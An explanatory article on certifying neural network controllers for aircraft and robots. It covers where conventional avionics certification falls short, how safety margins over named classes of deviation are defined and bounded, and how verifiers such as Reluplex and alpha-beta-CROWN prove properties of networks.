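# Certifying neural controllers against named deviations in inputs, parameters and operating conditions

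## Why can a neural controller not be certified from a list of its failure modes?

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system such as an aircraft, a car or a robot. Engineers adjust a large set of numbers until the network performs well on recorded examples or in simulated trials, rather than writing its behaviour as rules. Certification is the process by which an authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides that a design is safe enough to enter service. In aviation, this process developed around machines that people had designed part by part, and it relies on lists of the hazards, the ways each part can fail, the requirements and the code that meets them. For a neural controller, those lists do not describe the network's actual behaviour. One alternative is to certify that a safety requirement holds for every disturbance of a named kind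 up to a stated size.

### A controlled system and its network

An aircraft that has just touched down must roll to a stop along the middle of the runway. Its sideways distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line measure how well it is doing this. The controller is the function that turns measurements into commands, here steering commands. The plant is the physical system under control, here the rolling aircraft, or a mathematical model of it. Each command turns the aircraft a little, which changes the measurements and so affects the next command. Plant and controller, acting on each other over time, form a closed loop. One slightly wrong command does little harm because the next one can correct it, but the same error many times in a row can carry the aircraft off the runway.

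Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) worked through a hypothetical example for the FAA in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. A camera photographs the runway, software shrinks the picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a small neural network estimates the distance and angle. A conventional flight management system and autopilot then steer the aircraft, so the network performs only the estimation step of the controller. In other designs, a network produces the command itself. The difficulties below apply to both.

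The network is feedforward, meaning that numbers pass through it in one direction, layer by layer. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, with one piece for each pattern of units switched on and off. The runway network takes in 128 pixel values and passes them through layers of 16, 8 and 8 units to two outputs. It has about 2,300 weights and constants, which would fit on a few pages, but reading them would tell someone almost nothing about where the aircraft will go.

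Training sets the weights. For the runway network, the designers used 179,327 simulated images, each labelled with the true distance and angle, and an algorithm adjusted the weights step by step to reduce the average squared error. Imitation learning applies the same procedure to control, using examples that pair a measurement with the command an expert, perhaps a pilot or a slower trusted program, gave in that situation. A known weakness is that the examples contain little about how to return to the centre line, because a good expert seldom strays far from it. Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network steers a simulated plant, the designer's scoring rule adds points for staying near the line and deducts them for leaving the runway, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards commands that earned more points over the whole run. In both methods, the designer chooses what to score,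 and training determines the behaviour.

### How conventional certification works

Engineers begin with hazards. They list the system's functions for the aircraft and ask what would happen, in each phase of flight, if each function were lost or went wrong without anyone noticing. In the runway example, the top two entries are loss of lateral steering and incorrect lateral steering, and Paul and colleagues rate both as catastrophic. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, a catastrophic condition is one that would kill several people. Its probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it.

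Failure modes and effects analysis then starts with the individual parts. A valve can stick open or shut, a sensor can freeze or drift, and a wire can break. The engineer lists each failure mode and traces its effect on the aircraft. Where the failure of one part would be catastrophic, the engineer adds a second, independent part. The method works well because a valve has only a few ways to fail, and decades of service have shown what they are.

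Software does not wear out, so its mistakes are present from the start. The FAA therefore distinguishes a failure, in which a component, part or element stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in a requirement or design. AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020), a joint study by aircraft makers, suppliers, NASA and the FAA, notes that safety assessments do not quantify software reliability. They assign each piece of software an assurance level, from A for functions whose failure would be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. The level determines how much development work the manufacturer must do, and the assessment assumes that this work has kept design errors from contributing to a hazard.

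Most of the work under the DO-178C standard is tracing and testing. High-level requirements describe what the software must do externally, and designers refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from. At levels A, B and C, according to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*, designers must be able to trace the requirements to the source code. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. For the most critical software, the tests must exercise every decision in the program and every condition inside each decision, a rule NASA also applies to its own safety-critical code. If no test exercises a line of code, either a test is missing or the line implements a function that nobody asked for. According to AVSI, tracing and coverage together support the claims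 that the software does what it should and that it does nothing else.

### Where the chain breaks

SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on learned software, G-34/WG-114, in 2019. The committee's gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), compares existing standards with the way engineers develop such software. The committee later summarized the gap on a single page in its slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). People design conventional software for others to read and audit, and its code traces to functional requirements, whereas a machine produces the low-level design of a learned model, and that design does not trace directly to the system's purpose. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), by Bezzecchi,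 Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, discusses the consequences from industry's perspective.

The difficulty begins with tracing requirements. In the runway example, a high-level requirement states that the network shall compute the angle between the aircraft and the centre line whenever it receives a suitable image. In a conventional design, lower-level requirements would specify how to compute the angle. Paul and colleagues instead wrote a low-level requirement that the training data include every known, non-malicious variation of the input that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions, which leaves the computation itself unspecified. AVSI judged that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the system will meet.

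Reviewing the code does not help either. A neural network runs on a short program that multiplies, adds, sets negative numbers to zero and repeats. The same program could run a network that holds the centre line or one that steers away from it, since the two differ only in their weights. Reviewers cannot trace requirements to the weights because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, people cannot interpret the individual weights of a deep network. Test coverage is also uninformative, because every input passes through the whole network and a single test case, such as one photograph of a runway, can reach 100% coverage.

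Failure modes and effects analysis needs a part that can fail. Suppose that on a wet runway at dusk, the network estimates that the aircraft is one metre left of the centreline when it is three metres right of it. Every multiplication was correct, no unit has broken, and a fresh copy would give the same answer. The FAA would class this as an error, not a failure, but a design error has to be found before it can be corrected, and this one is spread across the weights that also produce the right answers.

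The hazard table in the runway study shows the limits of the old method. Its entries for the aircraft and the perception subsystem are familiar: lost or wrong steering, and lost or misleading correction data. It has two entries for the network. One is a "robustness failure", in which common noise or distortion that was absent from the training data leads to wrong outputs. The other is an input unlike the training data, which a filter should block, so that the network produces no output. Both entries describe kinds of input rather than something that broke. Paul and colleagues state that their list is not exhaustive, and they also count it as a failure condition when a network gives a wrong output for an ordinary image that was not in its training data.

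Since requirements on the network cannot rule that case out, the study relies on the equipment downstream. Three perception subsystems, each with its own camera, feed the flight management system, which must announce a failure when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This should help if one lens is dirty, but it helps less if the subsystems run copies of the same network and low sun causes all of them to err in the same direction. AVSI warned about this kind of replication in 2020, noting that manufacturers duplicate software to survive hardware failures because they assume the software itself is good enough, and that this assumption may not hold for learned software.

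In principle, engineers could list the linear pieces of the network and treat each as a mode. A network with 32 ReLUs has at most about four billion on-off patterns, many of which no input can produce. The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, have 300 hidden units each, so the upper limit for each network is a 91-digit number.

The remaining difficulty is a neural controller's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Testers of ordinary control software can try one value and reasonably expect nearby values to behave alike, except near a branch they can find in the code. AVSI cites experiments in which changes too slight for a person to notice made a learned system give wrong results. For example, changing the brightness of each of 128 pixels by one hundredth is invisible, but the effects add up if every change pushes the output the same way. In a closed loop,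 the resulting jump in the estimate jerks the steering, which alters the next image.

The old methods still apply to the processor, the cameras, the wiring and the code around the network, and AVSI called the existing guidance "necessary but insufficient". The missing links matter less at low criticality. Level D software needs no coverage analysis and has to trace only to high-level requirements, which a network can have. Collins Aerospace agreed a method of compliance with the FAA for a level D network that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them. The evidence consisted of a description of the network and its intended conditions of use, an account of the training data, and test results. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports compatibility with conventional assurance up to level C, for select applications. The runway system would be level A. Reinforcement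 learning also has less groundwork than learning from labelled examples, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target date for a separate gap analysis.

### Claiming a margin instead

The alternative starts from nominal conditions, meaning the inputs, parameters and surroundings the designers assumed. A deviation is a departure from these conditions that can be expressed as a number, a list of numbers or a signal over time. In an invented example, the claim is that for every crosswind up to ten knots, and every change of up to five per cent in the brightness of any pixel, the aircraft stays within five metres of the centre line until it stops.

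Such a claim covers the network as built, including any oddities in its weights, without listing what might go wrong inside it. The claim is false if even one combination of wind and brightness within those limits takes the aircraft six metres out. It also covers causes that nobody foresaw, such as a smeared lens, an ageing sensor or a low sun, as long as the change in pixel brightness stays within five per cent.

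The idea is an old one in engineering. The FAA's principles of fail-safe design include margins, or factors of safety, to allow for adverse conditions that designers have not defined or could not foresee. Someone still has to list the kinds of deviation, and if the list contains only wind and brightness, the claim does not cover fog. Conventional safety arguments have a similar gap. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) gives the example of an argument that all identified hazards have been eliminated, which may rest on the assumption that the engineers identified every credible hazard. The difference is that the new list contains measurable departures from design conditions, each with a size, instead of faults in parts that a network does not have.

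A claim of this kind differs from a claim of good average performance, which is what developers of learned systems usually report, but the two are easy to confuse. The committee's slides even treat safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at thresholds. The runway network's average squared error, summed over its two outputs, was between 2.7 and 3.7 on morning, afternoon and overcast test images and 15.7 on night images. Over the whole test set, about a quarter of it night images, the average was 6.4. For an airline that made one landing in twenty at night, the same network would average 3.9, simply because the mixture of conditions is different. None of these averages rules out a particular night image on which the estimate is wrong by enough to put the aircraft off the runway.

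Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, in meetings with industry, the FAA has listed "expected error", a statistical measure, separately from "sensitivity", the change in output that follows a disturbance of the input. Good results on one do not imply good results on the other. A controller can follow the centre line almost perfectly on average and still leave the runway after a tiny change in one image. A sluggish controller that always rolls a metre off the line may still keep the aircraft on the runway in every gust up to twenty knots.

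## What is a margin over a named class of deviations?

The runway claim about crosswind and pixel brightness is one case of a general claim that the closed loop meets the requirement under every deviation d in a set D. A breaking deviation is one under which the requirement fails. The margin is the largest deviation size up to which the claim holds.

### Tolerance is a set, a margin is a number

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, make this precise for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They start from a parametric system, a family of plants. A list of numbers, δ, specifies how a plant's runs start and how its state changes from one step to the next. The zero-deviation point, δ₀, is the value of δ for the plant the designers expected. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical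 Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, uses the example of a controller that pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. There δ consists of the cart's mass and the force of each push, and δ₀ is 1 kilogram and 10 newtons. The pole stays up at δ₀ but falls when the force is 20 newtons.

A controller tolerates a deviation δ if the closed loop with the corresponding plant meets the requirement. Its tolerance is the set of all δ that it tolerates. Because each δ is tested separately, this set can have any shape, including one with holes or several disconnected parts.

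To get a margin from it, choose a way of measuring distance from δ₀ and find the largest ball around δ₀ that fits inside the set. The margin is the radius of that ball:

margin = the largest r such that the requirement holds for every δ with ‖δ − δ₀‖ ≤ r

Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (*Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, 2024) define the same kind of quantity for disturbances that push on the plant at every step, and call it resilience. They point out that it is also the size of the smallest disturbance that makes the requirement fail. It is zero if the loop fails with no disturbance. For a set of starting states, it is the value at the worst start. If a requirement joins two conditions with "and", its margin is the smaller of the two margins, so engineers can work on the conditions one at a time. With "or", the combined margin can exceed both. In one of their examples, the undisturbed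 state lands on the border between two permitted boxes. The margin is zero for landing in a specific one of the boxes, but 0.5 for landing in either.

Many plant models include randomness, so "meets the requirement" needs a definition. Zhang and colleagues define it strictly, requiring every possible run to succeed, however unlikely. If a model draws gusts from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, a strict requirement will usually fail at δ₀ itself, so a strict claim needs a cap on the gusts.

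### Signal temporal logic and its robustness value

The requirement must be as exact as the set D. Reinforcement learning expresses a goal as a score, but some requirements, such as coming to a stop within three seconds, are hard to translate directly into a score. Zhang and colleagues therefore write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the sideways distance is below five metres". These can be combined using "not", "and" and "or", and the operators "always", "eventually" and "until" apply them to an interval of time. For the cart, the requirement is that the pole's angle always stays below one threshold and the cart's distance from its origin always stays below another.

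Each STL formula also has a robustness value, which measures how well a single run meets it. For an inequality, the value is the distance to the threshold, so if a signal must exceed 3 and equals 5, the value is 2. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest value in its interval and "eventually" takes the highest. A positive result means the run met the requirement, and a negative one means it did not. If an aircraft must stay within five metres of the centre line and never strays further than 3.8 metres, the landing's robustness value is 1.2.

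Despite its name, this value is not the margin, and the 2023 version of the tolerance work renamed it the "STL satisfaction value" to keep the two apart. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, draw the same distinction between robustness, which measures how well a system meets its specification under a given disturbance, and resilience, which measures the largest disturbance it can take. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) describes the idea behind robustness as a tube around a signal within which every other signal gives the same verdict. Saoud and colleagues note that this tube surrounds a finished run and takes no account of the dynamics. But a real disturbance arrives while the plant is moving, and the loop may damp or amplify it.

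A plant whose state is a single number x shows how much the two can differ. The next x is 1.2x + u, where u is the command, so without control any error grows by 20% at each step. The state must always stay between −0.5 and 0.5. One network commands u = −0.7x and a weaker one commands u = −0.25x. If both start at x = 0.4, the first halves x at every step and the second shrinks it by 5%. Both runs are therefore closest to the limit at the start, and both have a robustness value of 0.1.

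Suppose the sensor misreads x by up to e at every step. With the first network, each step halves the existing x and adds at most 0.7e, so the errors' effect on x never exceeds 0.7e / (1 − 0.5), or 1.4e. With the second network, the bound is 0.25e / (1 − 0.95), or 5e. The first network therefore keeps x within its limits for sensor errors up to 0.357, and the second only for errors up to 0.1. The robustness values of the undisturbed runs do not show this difference.

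### Where deviations enter the loop

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library for testing controllers trained by reinforcement learning, sorts deviations by where they enter the loop. The table sorts them in a similar way for a plant of the form next x = ax + bu.

| Class | What changes | A usual measure of size |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | The controller receives x + e instead of x | Largest e at any step |
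| Actuator error | The plant receives u + w instead of u | Largest w, or w as a fraction of u |
| Plant parameters | a or b differs from its design value | Percentage change |
| External disturbance | Something outside the loop adds to the next x | Largest push, or total energy |
| Delay | The command answers an earlier x | Time, or number of steps |
| Unmodelled dynamics | A further system, with its own memory, acts on the plant | Ratio of its output to its input |
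| Operating conditions | Light, weather or scene changes, often with several of the above | Position in a declared range |

Delay differs from the other errors because a late command may be exactly right for a state that has already passed. When Chen and colleagues delayed the signals of a simulated hopping robot, its controllers lost about two thirds of their score, because the robot falls if its gait is corrected too late to keep its balance.

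Unmodelled dynamics are parts of the real plant that the model leaves out, such as the bending of an airframe or the lag in a steering mechanism. Their output depends on what happened earlier, so a few numbers cannot describe them. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, represent them as an unknown block connected to the nominal plant. They assume only that the block's inputs and outputs satisfy a given constraint, so their proof holds for any block that does. They can treat a time delay the same way.

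Operating conditions are the hardest to measure. Blur and lighting act mainly through the sensor, but moving an object in the scene can also change the plant's response. Some systems have no natural distance between deviations. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) treats a deviation in a discrete-state system as a set of extra transitions missing from the model. The result is a collection of tolerated deviations with no radius. A separate constraint removes physically impossible transitions, so that a controller does not fail the analysis because of them.

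A class must also specify how the deviation may change over time. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark, allows a deviation to act at every step, once per run or at varying intervals. The choice matters because, when a plant has several state variables, a loop can be stable at each of two parameter values and still diverge if the plant keeps switching between them.

### What one small controller survives

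In the earlier example, the plant has a = 1.2 and b = 1, and the network commands −0.7x. Every real actuator has a limit, so we now limit the command to ±1. A network with two ReLUs can compute this limited command exactly.

Near zero the limit has no effect, and each step multiplies x by a − 0.7b, which is 0.5. The state returns to zero as long as this factor lies between −1 and 1. If only a changes, it can rise to 1.7, an increase of 42%. If only b changes, it can fall to 0.286, a decrease of 71%. If a rises and b falls by the same fraction r, the factor becomes 0.5 + 1.9r, which reaches 1 when r is 26%. The margins of 42% and 71% are therefore correct for each parameter alone, but the state no longer returns to zero if a rises and b falls by 30% together. Chen and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. When they combined several kinds of deviation, two of the strongest methods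 in their library fell below half of their normal score, a worse result than under any single kind.

The same loop also stays stable with a delay of one step. With a delay of two steps, each correction arrives so late that x oscillates with growing amplitude.

The 42% margin is correct, but it applies only when x starts near zero, because the command is limited. Beyond x = 1.43 the network's command is at its limit, and the next x is 1.2x − 1. At x = 5 the command exactly cancels the growth, and from any start beyond 5 the state grows without bound. If a rises by 25%, to 1.5, this threshold falls to 2. Control engineers call the set of starts from which the state returns the region of attraction, and here it shrinks long before stability near zero is lost. If x must return from every start up to 3, a can rise by only 11%. For starts up to 4, it can rise by only 4%.

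### Norms and scaling

Changing the norm, which is the way of measuring distance, changes the margin even if the controller stays the same. In the example, let p be the fraction by which a rises and q the fraction by which b falls. The loop stops being stable when 1.2p + 0.7q reaches 0.5. If the size of a deviation is the larger of p and q, the margin is 26%. If it is the straight-line distance, the square root of p² + q², the margin is 36%. If it is the sum p + q, the margin is 42%. The line between safe and unsafe plants is the same in all three cases. The margins differ because deviations of equal size form a square, a circle and a diamond, respectively, around the nominal point, and these shapes first touch the line at different sizes.

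The same choice arises for signals that vary over time. Suppose gusts push x directly, x starts at zero, and it must stay within 0.5. If the class limits each gust separately, the margin is 0.25. If it limits the square root of the sum of all squared gusts, a measure of energy, the margin is 0.433. This second margin is larger and allows a single gust of 0.43, but it excludes a steady push of 0.1 that lasts more than 18 steps, even though the controller could withstand that push indefinitely.

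Mass and force have different units, so engineers usually divide each deviation by a range they have declared for it. The documentation for MathWorks' *robstab*, a widely used tool for linear systems, defines the margin this way, so a value above 1 means that the loop is stable throughout the declared ranges. One of its examples has two uncertainties, one of them a parameter with a declared range of plus or minus 40%. The margin is about 1.6, so the parameter can vary by 64%. Halving both declared ranges would give a margin of about 3.2 for the same controller, so the margin means little without the ranges.

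Scaling can even change which of two deviations is smaller. Zhang and colleagues give two deviations for a simulated car whose nominal steering and speed multipliers are 20 and 0.5. The first changes them to 16.566 and 0.409, and the second changes them to 15.136 and 0.447. In the paper's normalised units, the distances from nominal are 0.190 and 0.184, so the second deviation is smaller. Measured as fractions of the nominal values, the distances are 0.250 and 0.265, so the first is smaller.

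For images, the size of a change under a convenient norm may have little to do with how much it harms performance. Chen and colleagues tested a camera-guided robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. Their strongest blur changed the image by only 13%, but the robot's performance fell to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the same frames seven times as much and barely affected performance. A margin measured in total pixel change would have to stop below the size of the blur, so it would exclude the larger brightness changes that the controller can handle.

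### Effects and causes

Suppose a class consists of every case in which the brakes deliver between 60% and 100% of the force the controller commands. It includes worn tyres, ice, standing water and overheated brake pads, provided each removes no more than 40% of the force. The proof concerns only the lost force, so it also covers causes nobody listed, just as the runway claim covered a smeared lens. This works only for a class defined by its effect on the control loop.

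*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a class of this kind. The plant receives the command plus an error that is never larger than a fraction α of the command. With α at 0.25, the class includes every plant that responds between 75% and 125% as strongly as the model, as well as errors that vary over time in any pattern within that limit. In the small example, each step under such an error multiplies the distance from zero by at most 0.5 + 0.7α, so the loop is stable near zero for any α below 71%, the same figure as for a constant fall in b. The wider class does not reduce the margin here, though in larger systems it often does.

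The margin does not cover a cause whose effect is larger than the bound, so someone still has to measure how much braking force an icy runway takes away. It also does not cover a cause that enters the loop at a second point. Ice weakens the steering as well as the brakes, and glare from it may cause camera errors. Separate margins for braking, steering and sensing do not cover changes in all three at once, just as 42% and 71% did not cover a joint change of 30%.

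Some causes produce an effect of a form that the named class does not include. Brakes that respond slightly late still exert some force just after the controller releases them and the command drops to zero. No fraction of zero equals that force, so even a very short delay falls outside a class whose error is proportional to the command. Ice under the left wheels alone makes the aircraft turn, and a model with a single braking force has no variable to represent that turn. In both cases the proof remains correct, but it does not cover the deviation the aircraft has met.

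### Bounds from below and above

Algebra gives the exact margin for the small plant. For most systems nobody can compute it, so engineers find lower and upper bounds. If a proof shows that the requirement holds for every deviation up to some size, that size is a lower bound, called the certified margin. The size of any deviation that breaks the requirement is an upper bound.

In the sensor error example, the true margin is 0.357. If the person writing the proof doesn't know the network's exact function, they may have established only that the command stays within 0.05 of −0.7 times the measurement. From a start at the limit of 0.5, the next x is then at most 0.25 + 0.7e + 0.05, which stays within 0.5 if e is at most 0.286, so the certified margin is 0.286. A tester simulates the loop from x = 0 with a sensor that always reads 0.4 too low. The state goes to 0.28, 0.42, 0.49 and then 0.525,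 which breaks the requirement. Together, the proof and the test show that the margin lies between 0.286 and 0.4. A tighter analysis of the network would raise the lower figure, and a more persistent search would reduce the upper one.

A failed proof at 0.3 does not give an upper bound on the margin, because the cause may be the loose bound on the network and not the controller. If a search finds nothing at 0.3, that does not give a lower bound, because a breaking deviation may still exist there. A tolerated deviation does not raise the lower bound either, because it is only one point on the sphere. For the simulated car, a search at the deviation of size 0.190 found only positive robustness values, yet the testers found a breaking deviation of size 0.156 elsewhere.

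The same two-sided approach is standard for conventional linear controllers. In MathWorks' *Robust Stability and Worst-Case Gain of Uncertain System*, three parameters each have a declared range of plus or minus 20%, and the software places the margin between 2.8830 and 2.8864 times that range. The loop is guaranteed to remain stable for deviations below the lower bound. For the upper bound, the software also returns parameter values that destabilise the loop, each about 58% away from nominal, which an engineer can check in the model.

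Such tools rely on the structured singular value, which John Doyle introduced in 1982. It is the inverse of the size of the smallest perturbation with a permitted structure that makes the loop unstable. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) notes that computing it is NP-hard, meaning no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the system grows, so research has concentrated on bounds. The margin is the inverse of the structured singular value, so an upper bound on the value gives a lower bound on the margin. *A novel iterative method to approximate structured singular values* (2016) notes that the bounds are often only coarse estimates of the exact value.

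A neural controller makes this harder by adding its own nonlinearity. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a program that first searches for a violation. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property by bounding the outputs of the whole loop, then divides the set of inputs into smaller pieces on which the bounds are tighter. If time runs out first, the result is "inconclusive", and the true margin lies somewhere between the largest deviation proved safe and the smallest known to cause a violation.

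## What can be proved about the network when only its inputs are disturbed?

The simplest proofs behind a certified margin cover the network alone, without the plant. They show that every output the network can produce is acceptable as long as its inputs stay within stated limits. Engineers call this open-loop verification because it ignores how the network's commands affect its later measurements.

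The limits usually form a box, with one interval for each input. For the runway network, the box could contain every picture in which each of the 128 pixels differs from a given photograph by at most 0.01. The property could be that the estimated distance from the centre line changes by at most half a metre. Tests cannot prove this, because even if each pixel could take only three values (darker, unchanged or brighter), the box would contain 3^128 pictures, or about 10^61. A verifier is a program that analyses the whole box at once. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in the box that breaks the property), or no answer in the time allowed.

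### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The usual test case is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, the angle between the two headings, and the two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

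Ten properties describe advice that any pilot would expect. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The box here covers a region of encounters rather than a small neighbourhood of one recorded input. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, count 186 questions of this kind, because four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each.

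Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, the first solver for these questions, in 2017. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, and it established the field. Reluplex represents a network as linear equations plus one condition per ReLU, then adds the negation of the property. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds. The solver uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to find values that satisfy the linear part, then repairs the ReLU conditions that these values break. If one ReLU needs repeated repair, the solver splits the problem into two cases, with that unit on and with it off. Most units never need a split, so it avoids most of the 2^300 on/off combinations. The original solving times still ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

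No known verification method is fast on every network. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) notes that verification is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues had shown how to turn a logic puzzle into a ReLU network, so that verifying the network solves the puzzle.

### Bounding every output

The best verifiers now compute limits on the output instead of searching for exact solutions. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how:

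y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

This y is the distance of x from zero, so it never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to establish that from the weights.

Interval arithmetic is the crudest method. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. The upper bound is valid but twice the true maximum, because the method bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same x and cannot both equal 1. In a deep network, this overestimation builds up from layer to layer.

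Linear relaxation keeps track of x. If a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the unit's output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α from 0 to 1

In the example, ℓ is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (−x + 1)/2 for the second. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and leaves an upper bound of 1, which is exact. For the lower bound, using the same slope α in both units gives 0, which is also exact. Slopes of 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second give a looser bound of −1.

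The program alpha-beta-CROWN applies this to whole networks, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* sets out the steps. To find an upper bound, the program starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's units, and the program repeats the step until only the inputs remain. It then maximizes that sum by setting each input to whichever end of its interval makes the sum larger. To get ℓ and u for a unit inside the network, it follows the same procedure with that unit as the output. One pass takes about as much computation as one gradient computation in training. The "alpha" refers to the adjustable slopes, which the program tunes to tighten the bound.

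### Branch and bound

Straight lines are not always enough. Another small network,

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

rises to a peak of 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 0.6. Intervals give a bound of 1, and the best choice of lines gives 0.75. The property is true, but neither method proves it.

Cutting the box in two at x = 0 and bounding each part separately solves this problem. For x below 0 both units are off, so y is 0. For x above 0 the first unit equals x and the second is at least half of its input, so y is at most x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5. The property therefore holds on the whole box. In the first example, cutting at 0 leaves only one of the two units on in each half, so even plain intervals are exact and the bound drops from 2 to 1.

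Branch and bound repeatedly splits the input region into smaller boxes. The verifier bounds the network's output over a box, discards the box if the bound proves the property there, and otherwise splits it and tries the pieces. It can split the longest side, or the side whose width times the slope of the bound is largest, since that input contributes most to the uncertainty. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of pieces at once.

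Splitting the input ranges works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. It is impractical for images, because splitting the range of each of 128 pixels in two would give 2^128 boxes. For larger networks, verifiers therefore split on individual ReLUs, as Reluplex did, and treat the on and off cases separately. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to how it includes these on-or-off conditions when computing bounds. A ReLU network has finitely many on-off patterns, so with enough time and exact arithmetic the splitting always ends in a proof or a counterexample.

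### From a yes-or-no answer to a margin

A verifier checks whether a property holds throughout one box of inputs. An engineer can find a margin by bisecting on the box's size, trying a larger box after a proof and a smaller one after a failure. This works because a property that holds throughout a box also holds in every smaller box inside it.

In the first example, let the nominal input be 0 and the requirement be that y stays at or below 0.8, so the true margin is 0.8. The search starts between 0 and 1. With linear relaxation, the proof succeeds at sizes 0.5 and 0.75, fails at 0.875 and 0.8125, and succeeds at 0.78125. After these five runs, the certified margin is 0.78125, and the input 0.8125 is known to violate the requirement. Each further run halves the gap between these two values.

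With intervals alone, the same five runs certify only 0.375, because the computed bound is always twice the box size. A longer search would never get past 0.4. On large networks, the search may also stop well below the true margin because the verifier runs out of time.

The result applies to one nominal input. A margin of 0.01 around one runway photograph does not apply to the next, so the engineer must repeat the search or choose a box that covers a whole region, as in ACAS Xu. The practical meaning of a margin also depends on which input is disturbed. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, a camera moves slightly and the network must still recognise the object in view. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 94 of the benchmark's 100 cases in 2025, but the movements were on the order of 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than any robot would detect.

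The LinearizeNN benchmark concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates those images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Combining the two networks gives one function with four inputs, so a box can describe positions and headings instead of pixel values. The property to prove is that the command stays within a stated distance of a linear formula. An earlier example assumed such a property, with a bound of 0.05 around −0.7 times the measurement. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to check how well these match real ones.

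### What current tools can prove

VNN-COMP, the annual competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, has compared verifiers on shared problems since 2020. The 2025 edition had 16 benchmarks in the regular track, which decided the ranking, and 9 in an extended track. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got zero for no answer, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and the others a proportion of that, so each benchmark counted equally.

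Of the seven tools in the ranking, alpha-beta-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600. NeuralSAT followed with 1,430.2, PyRAT with 1,228.4, CORA with 987.2, NNV with 796.4, nnenum with 740.3 and SobolBox with 593.3. Four of the benchmarks involve control:

| Benchmark | What the tools had to decide | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Whether the advice fits the ten properties | 186 | alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum answered all |
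| LinearizeNN | Whether a taxiing controller stays near a linear formula | 60 | Six of the seven tools answered all |
| cersyve | Whether learned safety proofs hold for controllers with two to six state variables | 12 | alpha-beta-CROWN answered all; NeuralSAT 10; CORA 11, with one wrong |
| LSNC-ReLU | Whether a learned stability proof holds for a simplified drone | 80 | alpha-beta-CROWN answered all; no other tool has a result |

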